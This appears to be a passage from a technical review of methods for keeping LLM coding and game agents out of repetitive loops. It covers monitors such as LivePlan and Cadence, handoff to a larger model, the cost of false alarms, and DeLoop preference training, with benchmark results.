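*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested LivePlan on 300 other software tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model and GPT-5.2 as the advisor. The results depended on the agent program. On mini-swe-agent, the agent solved 26.7% of tasks with LivePlan, 17.0% without a monitor and 34.0% with an advisor every five steps. On Moatless, it solved 35.3% with LivePlan and 30.7% with the five-step advisor.

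The likely reason is that mini-swe-agent does everything through free-form shell commands, which are hard to sort into phases, while Moatless has 11 tools with clear purposes. Rules can also miss failures in which the agent's actions look normal. In a separate test with GPT-5-mini, LivePlan never fired in 35 of 152 failed runs. In those 35, the agent had changed the wrong code, written faulty logic or fixed only part of the problem.

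Cadence, the monitor that Wang and colleagues propose, uses a model to judge the run at varying intervals. It first checks after five steps. If the agent is doing reasonably well, Cadence adds advice, lets the action run and waits two steps longer before the next check, up to 20 steps. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, Cadence discards the action, has the agent propose another and returns to checking every five steps.

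Cadence solved 42.3% of tasks on mini-swe-agent and 39.7% on Moatless. Its changing schedule seems to mainly affect token use. A version that checked every three steps, with the same choice between advising and discarding, solved 45.7% of tasks on mini-swe-agent but used 15% more tokens, and the difference in success could be due to chance. Removing the option to discard an action had a larger effect, lowering the success rate to 35.0%.

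These gains are mostly not evidence about loops. Two reviewers found 112 successful runs in which Cadence corrected a mistake that would probably have caused failure. They sorted the mistakes into wrong locations, faulty logic, incomplete repairs and misused tools, with no category for loops. Any of these mistakes could lead an agent to repeat an attempt, but the advisor had to supply a better idea. The gap between the two models probably matters too. When the agent ran on GPT-5-mini, a better coding model than Gemini 2.5 Flash in this test, Cadence raised success by only 4.7 points.

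### Letting a stronger model act

Good advice doesn't help if the agent can't carry it out. In 39.4% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the agent accepted valid guidance but didn't follow through on it. *Stop Going in Circles* avoids this by letting the stronger model take the actions itself.

When the paper's repeat rule intercepts an action by Jev, the small decision model, a larger language model takes the next two actions. Jev then resumes with an updated history. In the earlier example of the uncooled tomato, the larger model opened the microwave and took the tomato out. Jev then finished the task at step 34, whereas on its own it had still been stuck at step 100.

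| Method | Household tasks solved | Map tasks solved | Cooking games solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Jev, with its next-best choice in place of a repeat | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev, with help from a larger model (average of seven) | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| Larger model alone (average of seven) | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

Breaking the loop helped, but a better next action helped much more. Handing over to the larger model only when Jev was stuck reduced costs by 71% on household tasks, 31% on map tasks and 46% on cooking games, compared with using the larger model throughout.

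*Stop Going in Circles* also compares help after a detected loop with help at random moments, which makes it some of the best evidence that detecting loops is useful in itself. With GLM-5.3 as the larger model, taking almost the same number of actions in both versions, the agent solved 99% of map tasks with loop-triggered help and 74% with random help. In the cooking games, the figures were 86% and 75%. Part of the difference may arise because the larger model took two actions in a row after a loop but only one at a time in the random version.

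Stepping in after an agent starts looping can't undo earlier damage. With GPT-6-Astra as the larger model, 17 cooking games failed, all after Jev had taken an irreversible action, such as destroying an ingredient. When GPT-6-Astra made every decision, it won all 100 games.

*CANDID* also replaces actions when it detects a loop on a computer screen. It changed at least one action in 26 of the 34 successful tasks where its loop check triggered. The check also triggered in many tasks that failed, and the count doesn't show how many of the 34 would have succeeded without help.

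### What a false alarm costs

Suppose that every stuck run would fail and every healthy run would succeed if left alone. Let $P$ be the monitor's precision, $r$ the share of flagged stuck runs that an intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of flagged healthy runs that it ruins. Intervening then increases the number of solved tasks only if

$$P\,r > (1-P)\,d$$

A detector can be accurate enough to send warnings but far too inaccurate to stop runs. In the invented example at the start of this reference, the monitor raised 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones. If a warning rescues 30% of the flagged stuck runs and ruins 10% of the flagged healthy ones, warnings gain 24 tasks and lose 9. Ending every flagged run instead gains nothing and loses 90 tasks, although it saves the cost of continuing 80 stuck runs.

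*Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes a monitored agent system with a rule that ended long runs. After deployment, its developers switched the rule off when data showed that 97.4% of tasks that went past 15 steps succeeded.

Advice can also make an agent do worse. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), interventions guided by a model consistently lowered the success rate of agents that usually succeeded, sometimes disastrously. They raised it by only about 1 to 3 points for agents that usually failed. The paper recommends running a small pilot before using a monitor, to estimate how often interventions rescue failing runs and how often they disrupt runs that would have succeeded.

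LivePlan doesn't fit this pattern well, since it helped MiniMax on SWE-bench Verified even though the model already solved 74.2% of those tasks. Still, one of its failures looks like the result of a false alarm. MiniMax was reading through Ansible's code when the stagnation rule fired at step 14. The advisor correctly listed all five parts of the required fix. MiniMax began editing, later undid one of the correct changes, and submitted an incomplete fix. In the run without the monitor, it read until step 24 and then solved the task. Liu and colleagues blame the agent for not following good advice, but it may have needed those ten extra steps of reading.

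Such losses are hard to count because results vary between runs even without a monitor. Across the three models on SWE-bench Pro, tasks that the agent had solved without a monitor failed 44 times with the timed advisor and 11 times with LivePlan. But two runs without a monitor gave different results on roughly 120 tasks in total. If half of those changes were from solved to failed, about 60 solved tasks would fail on a second attempt with no intervention. Developers who want to know whether a monitor does harm need to run each task several times with it and several times without it.

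### Training the habit away

Developers can also train an agent's model to loop less instead of interrupting the agent. DeLoop, the training method by Chen and colleagues, takes its examples from the agent's own runs. Whenever the agent repeats a call, gets the same result and later does something else, DeLoop saves a pair of actions. The model is trained to avoid the repeated call and prefer the first later action that is neither a loop nor the same call.

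In the pair from the server-counting run, the action to avoid is the repeated search and the action to prefer is marking the server as visited. The program doesn't need a record of whether the agent solved the task, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B came from failed runs.

Training uses direct preference optimization, a standard method for learning from such pairs. For each one, it minimises

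$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the history just before the repeated call, $y^+$ is the preferred action and $y^-$ is the repeated call. $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those under the original model. The function $\sigma$ again gives a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, set to 0.05, controls how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls when the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the repeated call, compared with the original model.

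The loss can fall even if both the preferred actions and the repeated calls become less likely. In one training run, the average log-probability of the repeated calls fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while that of the preferred actions fell slightly, from −44.0 to −51.1. The model mainly learned to avoid the repeated calls. For a pair with exactly these values, the bracket equals 84.9 and the loss drops from 0.69 to about 0.01.

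Chen and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at 250 points where it had looped and let it choose again. Training reduced the share of repeated calls from 15.6% to 6.0%, but the model didn't choose the recorded escape from the loop any more often (19.2%, compared with 20.8% before training). Instead, it submitted a final answer in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%.

Some useful repetition disappeared as well. Repeated calls that returned something new fell from 10.6% of Qwen3-8B's actions to 5.8%. Because its runs also became much shorter, the number of useful repeats per task fell from about 1.6 to 0.3.

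Blocking repeated calls changes the model's behaviour much less than DeLoop does. Chen and colleagues tested a program that refused to run any call the agent had made before and returned the old result with a warning. Qwen3-8B still proposed repeated calls in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker and 13.6% with DeLoop. The blocker didn't save tokens, because the model has to write each call before the program can refuse it. A blocker this strict would also be dangerous for a coding agent, because rerunning a test after a successful fix would return the old failure.

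### Do fewer loops mean more solved tasks?

The table compares DeLoop with other changes to Qwen3-8B on 300 CodeGym tasks, with a summarised history.

| Change | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| End the run when a detector fires | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| Send a reminder when a detector fires | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| Refuse repeated calls | 5.7% (calls that ran) | 25.3% | 14.7 |
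| Make the model's choices more random | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| DeLoop with a higher learning rate | 0.7% | 19.3% | 1.6 |
| DeLoop with extra pairs from other kinds of task | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.9 |

Many of the rows come from a single run of the 300 tasks, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Even so, fewer loops clearly don't always mean more solved tasks. Training with a higher learning rate almost eliminated loops, but the agent took fewer than two steps per task and solved fewer tasks. Extra randomness was associated with both more loops and more solved tasks.

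Much smaller models show the same split between reducing repetition and raising success. When Gumaan blocked a half-billion-parameter model from repeating earlier calls, exact repeats fell from 31% to 8%, but success didn't change. Adding an instruction raised success by 17 points and didn't change repetition. In 18% of its outputs, the model wrote ordinary prose where the program needed a tool call, and a ban on repetition can't fix that.

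Reducing loops can still be worthwhile just for the tokens it saves. DeLoop cut Qwen3-8B's tokens per task by 47%. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of web research questions, the version with extra pairs reduced the share of runs with a loop from 22.4% to 1.2% without changing accuracy.

Larger models gained more from the training. DeLoop raised success on Qwen3-14B from 45.1% to 52.3%, while loops fell from 42.9% to 12.3%. The gain on Qwen3-32B, described earlier, was about 7 points. A more capable model may have better options once it stops repeating itself.

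But the drop in loops doesn't fully explain the gain. Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B on the 8,000 pairs from the smaller model instead of 2,331 of its own. Its loop rate fell further, to 9.3%, yet it solved 44.3% of tasks, slightly fewer than before any training. The two sets differed in both size and origin, so the cause is uncertain. Qwen3-14B may have learned something from its own escapes from loops that it couldn't learn from the smaller model's, or the bigger set may have trained it to give up too soon.
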